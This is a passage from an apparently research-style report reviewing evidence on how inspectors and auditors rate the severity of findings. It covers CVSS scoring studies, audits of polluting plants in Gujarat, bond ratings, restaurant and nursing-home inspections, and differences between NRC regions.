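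A much larger experiment comes from software security, where companies commonly rate flaws with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). In version 3.1, the reviewer answers eight questions about a flaw, such as whether someone can exploit it over a network, and a formula turns the answers into a score from 0 to 10. A score of 4.0 to 6.9 is medium, 7.0 to 8.9 is high, and 9.0 or more is critical.

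Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues (2023), in *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies*, recruited 196 people who used CVSS at work and asked each to score four flaws. They took the right answers to the questions they were studying from the official CVSS examples. Participants did not answer consistently in any of the cases.

Participants had the most trouble with the question about "scope", which asks whether an attack on the flawed component can also harm components beyond its security boundary. On each of five flaws, about 60% of participants answered no and 40% answered yes, although the right answer was no for three of the flaws and yes for the other two. Participants seem to have tended to answer no largely regardless of which flaw they were rating.

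That habit can make scores too high or too low. One of the flaws let an attacker take over the Chrome browser with a malicious image. Its official score is 8.8 (high), but a reviewer who wrongly answers yes to the scope question gets 9.6 (critical). On the two flaws where the right answer was yes, the 60% who answered no would tend to score too low. A company could correct such errors better by explaining the question than by telling its reviewers to be stricter.

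A wrong answer does not always change the severity class. The Chrome flaw and another in Adobe Acrobat have the same official answers, except that an attacker exploits the first over the network and the second through a file on the victim's computer. About 30% of participants got this answer wrong for Chrome and 40% for Acrobat. But the two flaws' official scores differ by only one point, 8.8 for Chrome and 7.8 for Acrobat, and both are in the "high" class. Counting disagreements over individual answers can therefore overstate how much reviewers disagree about severity.

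Some participants seem to have worked backwards from the class they wanted. One admitted to choosing an arbitrary answer about how an attacker gains access, because it would force a low score. Another thought that honest answers would give a misleading zero. These reviewers used the formula to record a judgement they had already made, so it offered little protection against bias.

Nine months later, Wunder and colleagues asked participants to score two of the same flaws again, mixed in with two they had not seen before. Of the 59 participants, 68% gave at least one of the repeated flaws a different severity class. Of the 118 repeated ratings, 67 (57%) stayed in the same class, 24 went down and 27 went up. Reviewers were therefore inconsistent with themselves, but they did not become more lenient or stricter overall.

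The two figures also suggest that the inconsistency was widespread. If each repeated rating had a 43% chance of changing class, independently of the others, about 68% of people would change at least one of their two ratings, which matches the observed share. The share would have been smaller if a few careless participants had made most of the changes. Retraining only the worst reviewers may therefore do little to improve ratings.

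Wunder and colleagues found no link between years of using CVSS and correct answers, although an earlier experiment by Allodi and colleagues had found that more experienced reviewers were more accurate. In the Wunder study, participants who said they consulted the official documents while scoring did better, but about 30% of all participants had never read them. All the personal factors together explained only about 12% of the differences in performance.

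These results probably overstate how much CVSS ratings vary in general, because Wunder and colleagues chose questions that experts had described as contentious. Participants also had less information than they would at work, where colleagues often check the scores. In an earlier experiment, which Wunder and colleagues summarise, Holm and Afridi asked 384 people to rate a mostly random selection of flaws using an older version of CVSS, and 38% of the ratings fell in a different class from the one in the main US government database. That suggests the disagreement extends well beyond a few contentious questions, though the database may also have been wrong in some cases.

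### Ratings with nothing at stake

These experiments are better evidence of noise than of bias, because measuring bias requires a right answer, and here that came from an expert, an earlier audit team or a set of official examples. They also leave out most of the pressures that might make reviewers rate real findings too low, such as the wish to avoid work or complaints. An NRC official who chose White in the survey did not have to defend the choice against a plant owner's engineers, and a Koeberg auditor who chose high did not have to face the manager responsible.

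The pressures missing from the survey could also push real ratings up. An official who rates a real finding Green may worry about being blamed for a later accident, but the survey participants had no reason to. We therefore cannot tell from the experiments whether real ratings are higher or lower than the participants' ratings.

In each experiment, someone other than the reviewers had already decided what the problem was and written it up. The NRC officials received findings that an inspector had already judged more-than-minor and had not screened as Green. Each finding came with a risk calculation and an assumed exposure time. The study therefore did not test how inspectors screen findings as Green.

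## Studies of how pay and working conditions change inspectors' reports

The volunteers in the rating experiments lost nothing if they chose the wrong class. Other researchers have compared how inspectors and auditors report under different pay and working conditions when their reports could close a factory or change what a company pays to borrow. The strongest of these studies is a randomised trial of pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat.

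### When the plant hires its auditor

The High Court of Gujarat created the audit system in 1996 because government inspections were failing to enforce pollution limits. Each plant with high pollution potential must submit a yearly audit, and the plants hired and paid private firms to do it. Most plants in the trial were textile factories. The auditors visit for about a day in each of three seasons, measure pollutants in the waste water and chimney gases, and report to the plant and the state regulator. As safeguards, the rules barred a firm from auditing the same plant for more than three years in a row and let the regulator strike off firms that filed false reports.

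Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues found in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013) that plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, although a proper audit of a textile plant would have cost roughly 40,000. Some auditors presumably reported readings they had never taken. The regulator trusted the reports so little that it reviewed them mostly as a formality.

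To check the auditors' reports, Duflo and colleagues hired engineering colleges to remeasure the same pollutants at the same outlets, using the same methods. The legal limit for particles in boiler smoke was 150 milligrams per cubic metre. The auditors reported 73% of plants between 75% and 100% of the limit and 7% above it, while the colleges found 19% in that range and 59% above the limit.

The colleges' readings did not bunch just below the limit as the auditors' did. Bunching can have innocent causes, since plants may clean up only as much as the law demands, or the regulator may have chosen a limit that most plants could narrowly meet. Either cause would have made the colleges' readings bunch too. The colleges also found more very clean plants than the auditors had. Duflo and colleagues suggest that auditors wrote down a narrow pass by default because it was cheaper than taking a measurement.

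Across all eight pollutants, the colleges found 56% of readings within the limit, while the auditors had reported almost 85%. The gap of 29 percentage points is a net figure, because any reading an auditor wrongly failed would cancel out one wrongly passed. The auditors therefore wrongly passed at least 29% of all readings.

### Assigned auditors, fixed fees and repeat measurements

In 2009 and 2010, with the regulator's agreement, Duflo and colleagues changed the rules for a randomly chosen half, approximately, of the 473 plants in the trial. They assigned each of these plants an auditor at random and paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool. The colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings without warning, typically ten days after the audit visit. In the second year, pay also depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the colleges'. The most accurate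 half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

By the last season of 2010, the gap between reported and actual compliance was about 5 percentage points at the treated plants, 81% smaller than at the others. Some false reporting continued, with auditors placing 39% of the treated plants' particle readings in the narrow band below the limit, compared with 14% for the colleges.

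Many audit firms, including 15 of the 34 active in 2010, worked under both sets of rules at once. Duflo and colleagues compared each firm's reports on treated plants with its reports on control plants, and found that readings from treated plants were 18 percentage points less likely to show compliance. Better firms taking the better-paid work therefore cannot fully explain the improvement. The result fits the idea that dependence lowers ratings, but the firms also knew that someone might check their work at the treated plants.

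The main threat to these comparisons is that roughly 30% of plants filed no audit report in a given year, and the dirtiest plants may have been the most likely not to file. When Duflo and colleagues reweighted the data to resemble the full set of plants, the estimated reduction in false passes went from 23 percentage points to 19, which is still large.

The treated plants also cut their pollution, which was 0.21 standard deviations lower than the other plants' about six months after the last audits. Most of the improvement was in waste water, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from zero. The reductions came from the dirtiest plants, so the share of readings within the limit rose by less than three percentage points, which could easily be chance.

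The way the regulator punished violations probably explains this pattern. It threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70% of cases where its own inspectors found pollution over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% of cases where pollution exceeded the limit by less than half. An honest report therefore risked severe penalties mainly for the worst polluters. Several untreated plants with extreme readings also raise the estimate. Capping the top 1% of readings reduces it to 0.11, although Duflo and colleagues believe the extreme readings were genuine because those plants had a record of violations.

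### Which change deserves the credit

The trial cannot show that any one change would have worked alone. The treated plants got random assignment, central payment, a higher fee and repeat measurements together, and there were too few plants to test each change separately. The 81% figure also comes from the final season, when the reward for accuracy was already in force.

People who cite the trial often overlook this. In a summary for managers with the same title as the paper, Harvard Business School attributed the false reports to plants choosing and paying their auditors. It also described false reports as "80% more likely" under the old rules, but an 81% reduction means they were roughly five times as common. *Outsider Oversight* (2022), a paper on audits of AI systems, mentions only that auditors were more accurate when they were paid from a common pool.

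The evidence about the separate parts is weaker. Reported pollution jumped by 0.26 standard deviations at treated plants at the start of the second year, when the reward for accuracy began, and did not jump at untreated plants. But the researchers had also just shown auditors how the accuracy formula scored their first-year readings, so some of the improvement may have come from this feedback. Audit firms whose readings the colleges had recently repeated also became more accurate at untreated plants, perhaps because they expected checks there too.

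Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes depend on each other. A flat fee from a central pool would not alone stop a plant from shopping around for a lenient auditor. An assigned auditor whom nobody checked could invent the readings and keep the fee, or take a bribe. In the threshold formula, the package increased the auditor's loss from a false pass and reduced the loss from an honest fail. They also warn that the effect could fade after two years, for example if the people repeating the measurements began to collude with the auditors.

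### Who pays for a bond rating

Credit rating agencies grade bonds by how likely the borrower is to repay. This resembles severity rating more than a pollution audit does, because analysts choose a class on an ordered scale and may wait years to learn whether they were right. In 1974 Standard and Poor's (S&P) stopped charging investors for its ratings and began charging the companies that issued the bonds.

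*Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) compared S&P's ratings before and after it began charging bond issuers instead of investors, using Moody's rating of the same bond as a benchmark. Moody's had begun charging issuers four years earlier, according to a 2011 summary of the work by Jiang and colleagues. S&P rated bonds lower than Moody's did while investors were paying it, but its ratings rose to match Moody's after it switched. They rose only for bonds that promised higher fees or had weaker credit, where the conflict of interest was likely to be greatest.

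Comparing the two agencies removes the effect of anything that influenced both equally, such as a recession, but not of other changes that occurred only at S&P around 1974. For instance, issuers may have given S&P's analysts more information once they became its clients. The link with fees makes a coincidence less likely. But issuers were paying Moody's throughout the comparison, so its ratings are a poor standard for judging whether S&P's were accurate. S&P may have been too strict before 1974, too generous afterwards, or both. Finding out would require comparing the ratings with later defaults.

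Other research links ratings to the rater's income. Duflo and colleagues describe work by Strobl and Xia, who compared the ratings that an issuer-paid agency and an investor-paid agency gave the same companies. The difference was larger where the issuer-paid agency seemed to have more business at stake.

Having investors pay does not guarantee neutral ratings either. *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (2018) found that participants' ratings leaned towards the position of their investor client, though less so when the rated company had sophisticated investors. The Progressive Policy Institute, a US think tank, argues that charging issuers produces a stronger and less biased signal than charging investors. It points out that better-rated securities defaulted less often even in the mortgage markets hit by the 2008–2009 crisis. That is evidence that the agencies ranked securities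 in roughly the right order, but they could have done so while rating every one a class too high.

### The inspector's working day

Government restaurant inspectors' reports in the United States vary with the inspectors' working conditions, even though restaurants neither choose nor pay the inspectors. Ibanez and Toffel (2017), in *Assessing the Quality of Quality Assessment*, analysed 12,017 food-safety inspections by 86 inspectors in Alaska and in one county each in Illinois and New Jersey. They compared separate visits by the same inspector to the same establishment, so lasting differences between inspectors or establishments could not affect the result.

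| Circumstance | Change in violations cited |
|---|---|
| Each inspection already completed that day | 3.15% fewer |
| Visit likely to run past the inspector's usual finishing time | 5.07% fewer |
| Each violation cited at the previous establishment | 1.51% more |
| Previous establishment had at least two more violations than at its last inspection | About 8% more |

These effects are small compared with the one in Gujarat. Inspectors reported an average of 2.4 violations per inspection, so one earlier visit that day reduced the count by less than 0.1. By the fifth visit the reduction would reach about 12%, but fewer than 3% of inspections came that late in an inspector's day.

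The schedules were not randomised, so inspectors might have left the cleaner kitchens until later. Ibanez and Toffel found that establishments inspected later in the day had slightly worse records, which would make the fatigue effect look smaller than it was. They also allowed for differences between the breakfast, lunch and dinner periods. When they allowed for each hour instead, the effect of running past the usual finishing time was no longer statistically significant, so that result is less secure than the others.

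A more basic weakness is that nobody reinspected the kitchens. Ibanez and Toffel assume that inspectors sometimes overlook violations but never cite ones that aren't there, and inspectors confirmed this in interviews. On this assumption, an inspector who has just left a filthy kitchen becomes more accurate at the next one. But that inspector could instead be treating borderline conditions too harshly, and the data don't show which is happening. The data also don't show whether inspectors failed to notice the unreported violations, which would make them missed findings, or noticed them and decided they weren't worth recording, which would be much like an NRC inspector screening a deficiency as minor.

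In the published version, *How Scheduling Can Bias Quality Assessment*, Ibanez and Toffel measure fatigue by how long an inspector has already spent inspecting that day. They estimate that inspectors would cite 11% more violations if the schedule effects disappeared and the effects of the previous visit doubled. Doubling the previous-visit effects would use one bias to offset another. In the working paper, removing the fatigue effect alone adds 3.1% to the number of violations cited, and removing the finishing-time effect alone adds 1.4%.

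Ibanez and Toffel, in *Online Supplement to How Scheduling Can Bias Quality Assessment*, translate the 11% into 44% fewer hospital admissions for foodborne illness. They offer this as an illustration that assumes the extra violations would be as dangerous as those inspectors already cite. If they were half as dangerous, the reduction would be 22%. Inspectors cited more non-critical violations than critical ones on average, so the violations that tired inspectors leave out may be mostly non-critical.

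### Ratings without a measurable truth

The colleges in Gujarat could test an auditor's honesty by taking another sample from the same outlet. Some of the facts behind a severity rating are just as easy to check, such as whether a pump starts or when it last passed a test, and the Gujarat results apply fairly directly to these. No instrument can measure whether a weakness in operator training is serious, so another person has to check that rating using their own judgement.

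Paying reviewers to agree with that second judgement could make under-classification worse. Suppose ten of 100 findings are significant, and an experienced checker rates five of the ten low out of habit. A reviewer who correctly rates all ten high will seem to have made five mistakes, while one who shares the checker's habit and rates the same five low will get a perfect score, so a bonus for accuracy would reward under-classification. The colleges' measurements were not perfect either, but there was little reason to think they shared the auditors' bias.

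The auditors also competed for clients who wanted a pass, at prices that often did not cover the cost of taking samples. NRC inspectors do not depend on the plant for their next job. Contractors' staff who review their own employer's restart are closer to the auditors' position, but their pay does not normally depend on undercutting a rival. The 29-point gap is therefore not a reasonable estimate of how often nuclear reviewers rate findings too low.

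Similar bunching may be easier to look for elsewhere. A cluster of risk estimates just below the boundary between Green and White would be suspicious, especially if analysts had chosen the assumptions after seeing a first result. But in Gujarat, only the colleges' measurements ruled out the innocent explanations, and such a cluster would likewise prove little until someone independently recalculated the risks.

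## What second inspections find

Nursing-home inspectors in the United States must judge things they can't measure, such as whether poor care has harmed a resident. Federal inspectors repeat these judgements at some of the homes. The results are one of the longest records of how first ratings compare with those made by outsiders.

State agencies inspect nursing homes for the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency that runs the main public health insurance programmes. A team visits each home at least once every 15 months. It reads the records of a sample of residents, interviews them and their families, and watches the staff at work. The inspectors record each failure to meet a federal standard as a deficiency, their word for a finding, and grade it from A to L by severity and scope.

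| Severity | Isolated | Pattern | Widespread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate jeopardy (actual or potential death or serious injury) | J | K | L |
| Actual harm to at least one resident | G | H | I |
| No actual harm yet, but a risk of more than minor harm | D | E | F |
| Risk of minor harm at most | A | B | C |

The most important boundary is between F and G, because deficiencies graded G or above count as serious. A loose handrail that could cause a bad fall might be graded D, but one that has already caused a resident to fall and break a hip might be graded G. Inspectors must return to check that the home has corrected serious deficiencies, and a home that has them on two successive inspections faces immediate sanctions, such as fines or a stop on payments for new residents.

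### How the federal team checks the state's work

Each year CMS must check at least 5% of the homes that the states inspect. In about four-fifths of these checks, federal staff watch a state team at work. The rest are comparative surveys, in which a federal team reinspects the home by itself within two months and compares its results with the state's.

Most of the evidence here comes from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress. GAO's *Nursing Homes* (2008) covers 976 comparative surveys from fiscal years 2002 to 2007. Its totals for "understatement" combine serious deficiencies that the state never cited with those it cited at too low a level.

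The two reports can differ even if the state made no mistake, because a resident may have arrived or become ill after the first visit. When federal inspectors find a deficiency that the state did not cite, they must therefore record whether the state team should have cited it, given the evidence available at the time.

That question makes a large difference to the results. *Nursing Home Reform* (Allen, 2007) reports that 28% of comparative surveys in 2006 found serious deficiencies that the state inspection had not. Federal inspectors confirmed that the state had missed a serious deficiency in only 15.3% of that year's surveys, so just comparing the two reports would have nearly doubled the apparent error rate.

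The earliest national figures lack this confirmation. GAO's *Nursing Homes* (2005) reports that 34% of comparative surveys in 1998–2000 found serious deficiencies that the state had not identified, followed by 22% in 2000–2002 and 28% in 2002–2004. GAO also examined the federal inspectors' worksheets for five large states. In 18% of 73 surveys, the state had either failed to cite a serious deficiency or rated it too low, but the report does not separate the two errors. The share ranged from 8% in Ohio to 33% in Florida.

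### Missed deficiencies, by year and by state

In the 2008 report, 142 of the 976 comparative surveys (about 15%) found at least one serious deficiency that the state had missed altogether. GAO's *Nursing Homes* (2010) added another year of data and printed CMS's preliminary figures alongside GAO's. The table gives the percentage of comparative surveys with each kind of error.

| Fiscal year | Missed (GAO) | Missed or rated too low (GAO) | Missed (CMS) | Missed or rated too low (CMS) |
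|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2002 | 13.8 | 13.8 | 14.8 | 15.4 |
| 2003 | 17.5 | 19.3 | 20.2 | 21.4 |
| 2004 | 11.1 | 11.7 | 12.1 | 15.8 |
| 2005 | 14.3 | 17.4 | 18.7 | 21.7 |
| 2006 | 15.3 | 15.9 | 16.7 | 21.9 |
| 2007 | 14.7 | 16.5 | 15.6 | 21.5 |
| 2008 | 12.3 | 14.1 | 13.9 | 19.9 |
| 2009 | – | – | 8.2 | 15.3 |

GAO called the long-term trend in missed deficiencies unclear. With roughly 160 comparative surveys a year, chance alone would typically move a yearly figure by nearly three percentage points. GAO's figures vary by no more than that, so they are consistent with a constant rate of about 14%.

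CMS's figure of 8.2% for 2009 is harder to explain by chance, but CMS changed how it recorded errors in October 2008, at the start of that fiscal year. Some regional offices had been using the question about missed deficiencies to record ratings that were too low, so CMS added separate fields for those ratings. Some of the apparent improvement may therefore come from better record-keeping. Figures this old also cannot show how well state inspectors perform today.

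From 2002 to 2007, nine states missed serious deficiencies in at least a quarter of their comparative surveys, while seven states missed none. But most states had few surveys. New Mexico, South Dakota and Wyoming each missed serious deficiencies in four of 12 surveys (33%). If every state had the national error rate, a state with 12 surveys would still have about an 8% chance of four or more misses and a 15% chance of none. With some 50 states, several would have very high or very low rates by luck.

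Some of the spread is probably real. Federal staff who watched state teams at work gave below-satisfactory ratings more often than average in six of the nine states. But when GAO added the 2008 results, eight of the nine states improved. Improvement was likely even if nothing had changed, because GAO had chosen these states for their unusually high rates. New Mexico's rate for the original period also fell from 33% to 25%, apparently because CMS had decided that one of the federal citations used as a reference was rated too high, and downgraded it from serious to lower-level.

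Lower-level deficiencies, graded D to F, were much easier to miss. About 70% of comparative surveys found at least one that the state had not cited, and the average was 2.5 per survey. CMS questioned whether "at least one" was a sensible threshold for such common problems. If a home has eight deficiencies and inspectors have a 10% chance of missing each one, they will miss at least one 57% of the time. GAO kept the threshold because small problems can become serious if nobody makes the home correct them.

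### Deficiencies rated too low

To isolate under-classification, GAO looked for deficiencies that both teams had cited but only the federal team had rated serious. It found 71 and read the federal inspectors' comments on them. The state's rating had been too low in 27 cases and appropriate at the time in 22. The comments on the other 22 were missing or inconclusive, so the state had under-classified between 38% and 69% of these deficiencies.

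Adding the 27 confirmed cases of under-classification raised the share of surveys with understatement by only about one percentage point. Missed deficiencies were far more common, with 143 serious ones in the "quality of care" category alone. Even if all 22 unclear cases were also under-classified, missed deficiencies would outnumber under-classified ones by about three to one.

CMS's figures suggest a larger problem than GAO's do. In 2006, including ratings that were too low raised CMS's total by more than five percentage points but raised GAO's by less than one. GAO's figures are more credible because CMS had not removed duplicates and data-entry errors or read the comments to rule out cases where a resident's condition had worsened between the visits. But GAO's count could easily be too low, because it included only cases the comments confirmed, and federal inspectors did not have to comment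 on ratings.

GAO had found much more under-classification in 2003, when it reread state inspection reports instead of reinspecting the homes. According to its 2005 and 2008 reports, it reviewed 76 inspections of homes that had a history of harming residents but whose latest inspection had rated the quality-of-care problems below the level of harm. In 39% of the inspections reviewed, the state's own report documented problems that should have been rated as actual harm, including severe weight loss and falls that broke bones.

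Rereading avoids the problem of changing conditions, because the second reader judges the same facts as the first. But GAO chose inspections where under-classification was especially likely, so the 39% is not a general error rate. Rereading also cannot reveal anything the inspectors didn't write down. The proportion of missed to under-classified findings therefore depends heavily on how the inspections are checked. A return visit can find both, while a file review finds mainly under-classification.

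Neither exercise counted serious deficiencies that the state cited and the federal team missed, or state ratings that were too high. GAO's figures therefore show that state inspectors understated some deficiencies, but not that they understated deficiencies more often than they overstated them.

### What inspectors and their directors blamed

In 2008 GAO used web questionnaires to ask state inspectors and the directors of their agencies why understatement happened. GAO's *Nursing Homes* (2009) reports replies from 2,340 of 3,819 eligible inspectors (61%) and from 50 directors (98%). Pennsylvania's agency told its inspectors not to respond. GAO tested the questionnaires on a few inspectors and directors. It based the questions on causes it had identified in earlier work, so the results partly reflect what it already suspected.

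About 30% of inspectors had worked for less than two years, and 64% of directors said that inexperienced inspectors at least sometimes contributed to understatement. GAO also compared the nine states where comparative surveys had most often found missed serious deficiencies with the ten where they had found them least often.

| | Ten states with least understatement | Nine states with most understatement |
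|---|---|---|
| Vacant inspector posts | 12% | 24% |
| Inspectors with less than two years' experience | 25% | 38% |
| Inspectors who said initial training was not enough to rate deficiencies properly | 16% | 29% |
| Inspectors who wanted more training in rating deficiencies | 16% | 34% |

These differences are better evidence than opinions alone, because the measure of understatement came from federal inspectors. But states with many new inspectors also tend to have staff shortages and rushed inspections, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of inexperience from the effects of shortages and rushing.

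Some directors also complained about unclear guidance. CMS's definition of actual harm excludes deficiencies with only "limited consequence to the resident", and 44% of directors said confusion about the definition at least sometimes led to understatement. One director did not know whether dehydration counted as actual harm if a hospital had reversed it. The questionnaire asked only about understatement, so it could not show whether the confusion also led to ratings that were too high.

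About 53% of inspectors said supervisors at least sometimes changed their ratings, and 54% said supervisors at least sometimes removed deficiencies. In the seven states with no missed serious deficiencies, 4% of inspectors reported frequent changes to ratings, compared with 12% elsewhere. GAO acknowledged that it could not determine from these responses whether the inspector or the supervisor was right. Some supervisors may have been removing claims that the inspector had not supported with evidence.

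Inspections with D to F deficiencies also went through fewer stages of review, about two on average, compared with three for those with immediate jeopardy. In 26 states, nobody from the agency's central office reviewed the lower-level cases. Supervisors mostly checked whether the evidence supported the citations, which helps catch ratings that are too high but does little to catch those that are too low. GAO had recommended in 2003 that CMS require states to review a sample of reports with lower ratings, but CMS did not do so.

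About 20% of inspectors said their agency avoided citing some deficiencies, for instance by letting homes correct problems off the record. Only four directors admitted to any such practice. Inspectors may have mistaken ordinary management for a hidden policy, and one director agreed that staff may take it as an instruction when the ratings they assign are repeatedly lowered.

The inspectors' reports of such practices also match the comparative surveys poorly. More than 40% of inspectors in Nebraska reported at least one, yet Nebraska was among the ten states with the least understatement. No more than 10% reported any in Alabama, Oklahoma and Tennessee, which were among the nine states with the most understatement. Either these practices had little effect on serious deficiencies, or the questionnaire or the comparative surveys were inaccurate for those states.

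Directors in 12 states reported outside pressure from homes, the industry or politicians, and seven of them said it at least sometimes contributed to understatement. In one state, which GAO does not name, officials said industry groups had threatened to block the director's appointment if serious citations increased. That state's agency also abandoned an inspection under pressure from the home and asked CMS to finish it. Six weeks later, a federal team found many of the same problems. This is good evidence that the state's inspectors had been right, but it is a single case.

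In January 2000 CMS introduced immediate sanctions for homes with serious deficiencies on successive inspections. The change offers a rough test of whether inspectors avoid high ratings that trigger sanctions. The number of G ratings fell from about 10,000 in 1999 to 7,700 in 2000, and GAO thought some states might be avoiding such ratings. But the threat of sanctions may also have improved care. If inspectors had started hiding serious deficiencies, federal teams should have found more that the states had not reported. Instead, the share of comparative surveys that found such unreported deficiencies fell from 34% to 22% at around that time. These shares are unconfirmed and cover periods that don't exactly match the rule change, so they weaken the case for avoidance but don't rule it out.

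### Changed conditions and stricter inspectors

CMS has tried to make state and federal inspections more comparable. It asks federal teams to arrive 10 to 30 working days after the state inspection, include at least half of the residents the state sampled, and use the same number of inspectors. In 2007 the average state visit took 12.6 inspector-days and the average federal visit took 12.9, so more staff time cannot explain much of what the federal teams found that year. But the average gap between visits was 38.5 working days in CMS's New York region, well over the limit, compared with 15.4 in its Boston region.

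Second inspections can find more missed deficiencies because the checking has improved. In 2002, only 13% of comparative surveys included half of the state's sample of residents, but after CMS required this, about 78% did. Between 2002 and 2003, the share of surveys with a missed serious deficiency rose from 13.8% to 17.5%, and the share with a missed lower-level deficiency rose from 55% to 66%. State inspectors may have performed no worse than before, since seeing the same residents made it easier for federal teams to establish what the state should have noticed.

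The federal inspectors who find a deficiency also decide whether the state should have cited it. Knowing about the problem may make the earlier signs seem more obvious than they were. Regional officials told GAO that state inspectors generally accepted the federal decisions, but CMS did not set up a formal process for disputing them until October 2007.

Even two equally good teams would each find problems that the other missed. Suppose a home has 100 deficiencies and each team independently finds 70 of them. Each team will find 21 that the other missed. A report that counts only the second team's extra discoveries will make the first team look less competent, although both performed equally well. The first team still missed 30 deficiencies, including nine that neither team found.

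Federal inspectors may also differ in their standards. When staff from CMS's Denver office watched state teams, they rated the teams below satisfactory at deciding on deficiencies only once in 140 visits (0.7%). The next lowest rate for any office was 3.3%. Wyoming and South Dakota, both in the Denver region, never received such a rating, yet each had missed serious deficiencies in a third of its comparative surveys. State inspectors may take more care when someone is watching, or the Denver staff may have been too generous.

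Finding more deficiencies does not necessarily mean rating them more accurately. CMS tested a new inspection method that used larger samples of residents and structured interviews. Inspectors who used it cited more deficiencies, including more at level G, but an independent 2007 evaluation, which GAO describes, found no evidence that it made inspections more accurate.

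## What audits of ratings in the nuclear industry show

The nursing-home figures came from sending a second team back to the same homes. GAO and the NRC's Inspector General have both audited the NRC's ratings, but they worked mostly from its records and from interviews. They learned a good deal about whether NRC staff rate findings the same way, but much less about whether the ratings are too low.

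### Four regions, one manual

The NRC runs most of its reactor inspections from four regional offices, which all follow the same manual. GAO's *Nuclear Power* (2013) compared what the four offices recorded from 2000 to 2012. For certain violations, such as deliberate ones or those that obstruct its oversight, the NRC uses severity levels instead of colours, from IV (the least serious) to I. In the table below, "low-rated" means Green findings and Severity Level IV violations, and "high-rated" means anything above those.

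| | Region I (Northeast) | Region II (Southeast) | Region III (Midwest) | Region IV (West) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reactors | 26 | 33 | 24 | 21 |
| Inspection hours | 562,800 | 532,200 | 505,300 | 396,100 |
| Low-rated findings | 2,518 | 1,885 | 3,148 | 3,225 |
| Low-rated findings per reactor | 96.8 | 57.1 | 131.2 | 153.6 |
| Low-rated findings per 1,000 hours | 4.5 | 3.5 | 6.2 | 8.1 |
| High-rated findings | 54 | 64 | 93 | 46 |
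| High-rated findings per reactor | 2.1 | 1.9 | 3.9 | 2.2 |

Region IV had the fewest reactors and the fewest inspection hours, yet it recorded the most low-rated findings. It recorded 2.7 times as many per reactor as Region II, and about 2.3 times as many per inspection hour. GAO's ratio of more than 3.5 after allowing for inspection hours is too high, because GAO also divided the findings per 1,000 hours by the number of reactors, although regions with more reactors already spend more hours inspecting them.

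GAO concluded that the regions differed less in their high-rated findings than in their low-rated ones. This is true of three regions, which recorded between 1.9 and 2.2 high-rated findings per reactor, a spread no larger than chance would produce. Region III recorded 3.9, because it had more than three times as many Severity Level III violations as the others. If Region III is included, total high-rated findings vary slightly more between regions than total low-rated findings do. NRC officials told GAO that staff treat high-rated findings more consistently because headquarters reviews them. The figures support that only if something other than inconsistent treatment explains Region III's extra violations.

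NRC officials also suggested several reasons why the number of low-rated findings might differ between regions even if every region rated correctly, but most of them fit the data poorly. Region IV spent 17% more inspection hours per reactor than Region II, which is far too little to explain 2.7 times as many findings, and Region I spent the most hours per reactor but did not record the most findings. Reactor age is also a poor explanation, since older reactors might be expected to have more faults and Region IV's were the youngest. Extra inspections of troubled plants are an unlikely explanation too, because reactors in Regions II and IV had spent about the same time under increased oversight.

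Ownership fits the regional differences in findings better. About 94% of Region II's reactors belonged to companies that ran several plants, compared with 24% of Region IV's, and such companies often respond to a finding at one plant by fixing the same problem at all of them. But Region III had a larger share of these reactors than Region I and still recorded more findings per reactor. With only four regions to compare, nobody could separate the effect of ownership from other differences between the Southeast and the West.

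The remaining explanation is that the regions rated differently. Some NRC staff, including resident inspectors in Region IV, told GAO that Region IV pursued low-rated findings more aggressively and that some managers interpreted the more-than-minor criteria differently. Regions could also combine several problems into one finding or split one problem into several, which changes the number of findings even if everyone agrees on the risk. About 1.4% of Region IV's findings were high-rated, compared with 3.3% of Region II's, which is consistent with Region IV writing up small problems that Region II dismissed as minor. But the percentages would look the same if Region II's plants had fewer small problems.

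### Why the counts cannot say which region was right

The counts show a difference between regions, but they don't show whether anyone under-classified problems, because the true number of problems is unknown. If every reactor really had 57 more-than-minor problems of low significance over the 13 years, Region II was right and Region IV was far too strict. If every reactor had 154, Region IV was right and Region II failed to record nearly two-thirds of them. If every reactor had 100, Region II left out 43 per reactor and Region IV recorded about 54 too many.

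An outside panel could settle part of this by re-rating files from both regions. But inspectors do not routinely document minor issues, so the panel would have little to read about the problems Region II dismissed. It might find that some of Region IV's Green findings should have been minor, but it could rarely show that a Region II minor issue should have been Green. Over-classification at this boundary is therefore much easier to prove from the published record than under-classification.

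Similar faults can receive different colours without the ratings being inconsistent. NRC officials described two plants where similar faults had disabled auxiliary feedwater pumps. One finding was White and the other Green, because losing the pump mattered more at the first plant.

From 2009 the regions tried to make their practices more consistent. They lent each other inspectors, sent managers to visit other regions, discussed difficult cases by video and reviewed samples of each other's inspection reports. Officials told GAO that these samples were too small to support conclusions about the whole agency. GAO recommended that the NRC properly analyze what caused the differences, and the NRC agreed.

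According to the NRC's *Recommendations to Revise the Reactor Oversight Process Baseline Inspection Program* (2026), the gap between regions peaked in 2013 and narrowed after new guidance and training in 2015. The number of Green findings also began to fall that year. The NRC splits these findings into those its inspectors discovered and those that became apparent on their own, such as when a pump failed a test. Self-revealed findings fell by 25% to 50% over 20 years, while those inspectors discovered fell much more steeply between 2015 and 2020.

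Better maintenance should reduce both kinds. The kind that depends more on an inspector's judgement fell more steeply, which suggests that inspectors had also become less willing to call a problem more-than-minor. Other changes could have contributed, including a 2019 rewrite of the NRC's examples of minor issues and the pandemic, which disrupted inspections in 2020. The regions may therefore agree more than they did partly because they all record fewer problems. This would be an improvement if Region IV had been too strict, but it could equally mean that the rest of the country now omits problems it should record, as Region II did.

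### What the Inspector General checked

The NRC's Office of the Inspector General audits the agency independently of the managers who run its programmes. Its first audit of the colour ratings, *Review of NRC's Significance Determination Process* (2002), came two years after the NRC introduced them. At that time, if a finding did not screen as Green, inspectors were supposed to do a simplified risk analysis before specialists did a fuller one. The NRC had designed the simplified analysis to err towards higher ratings.

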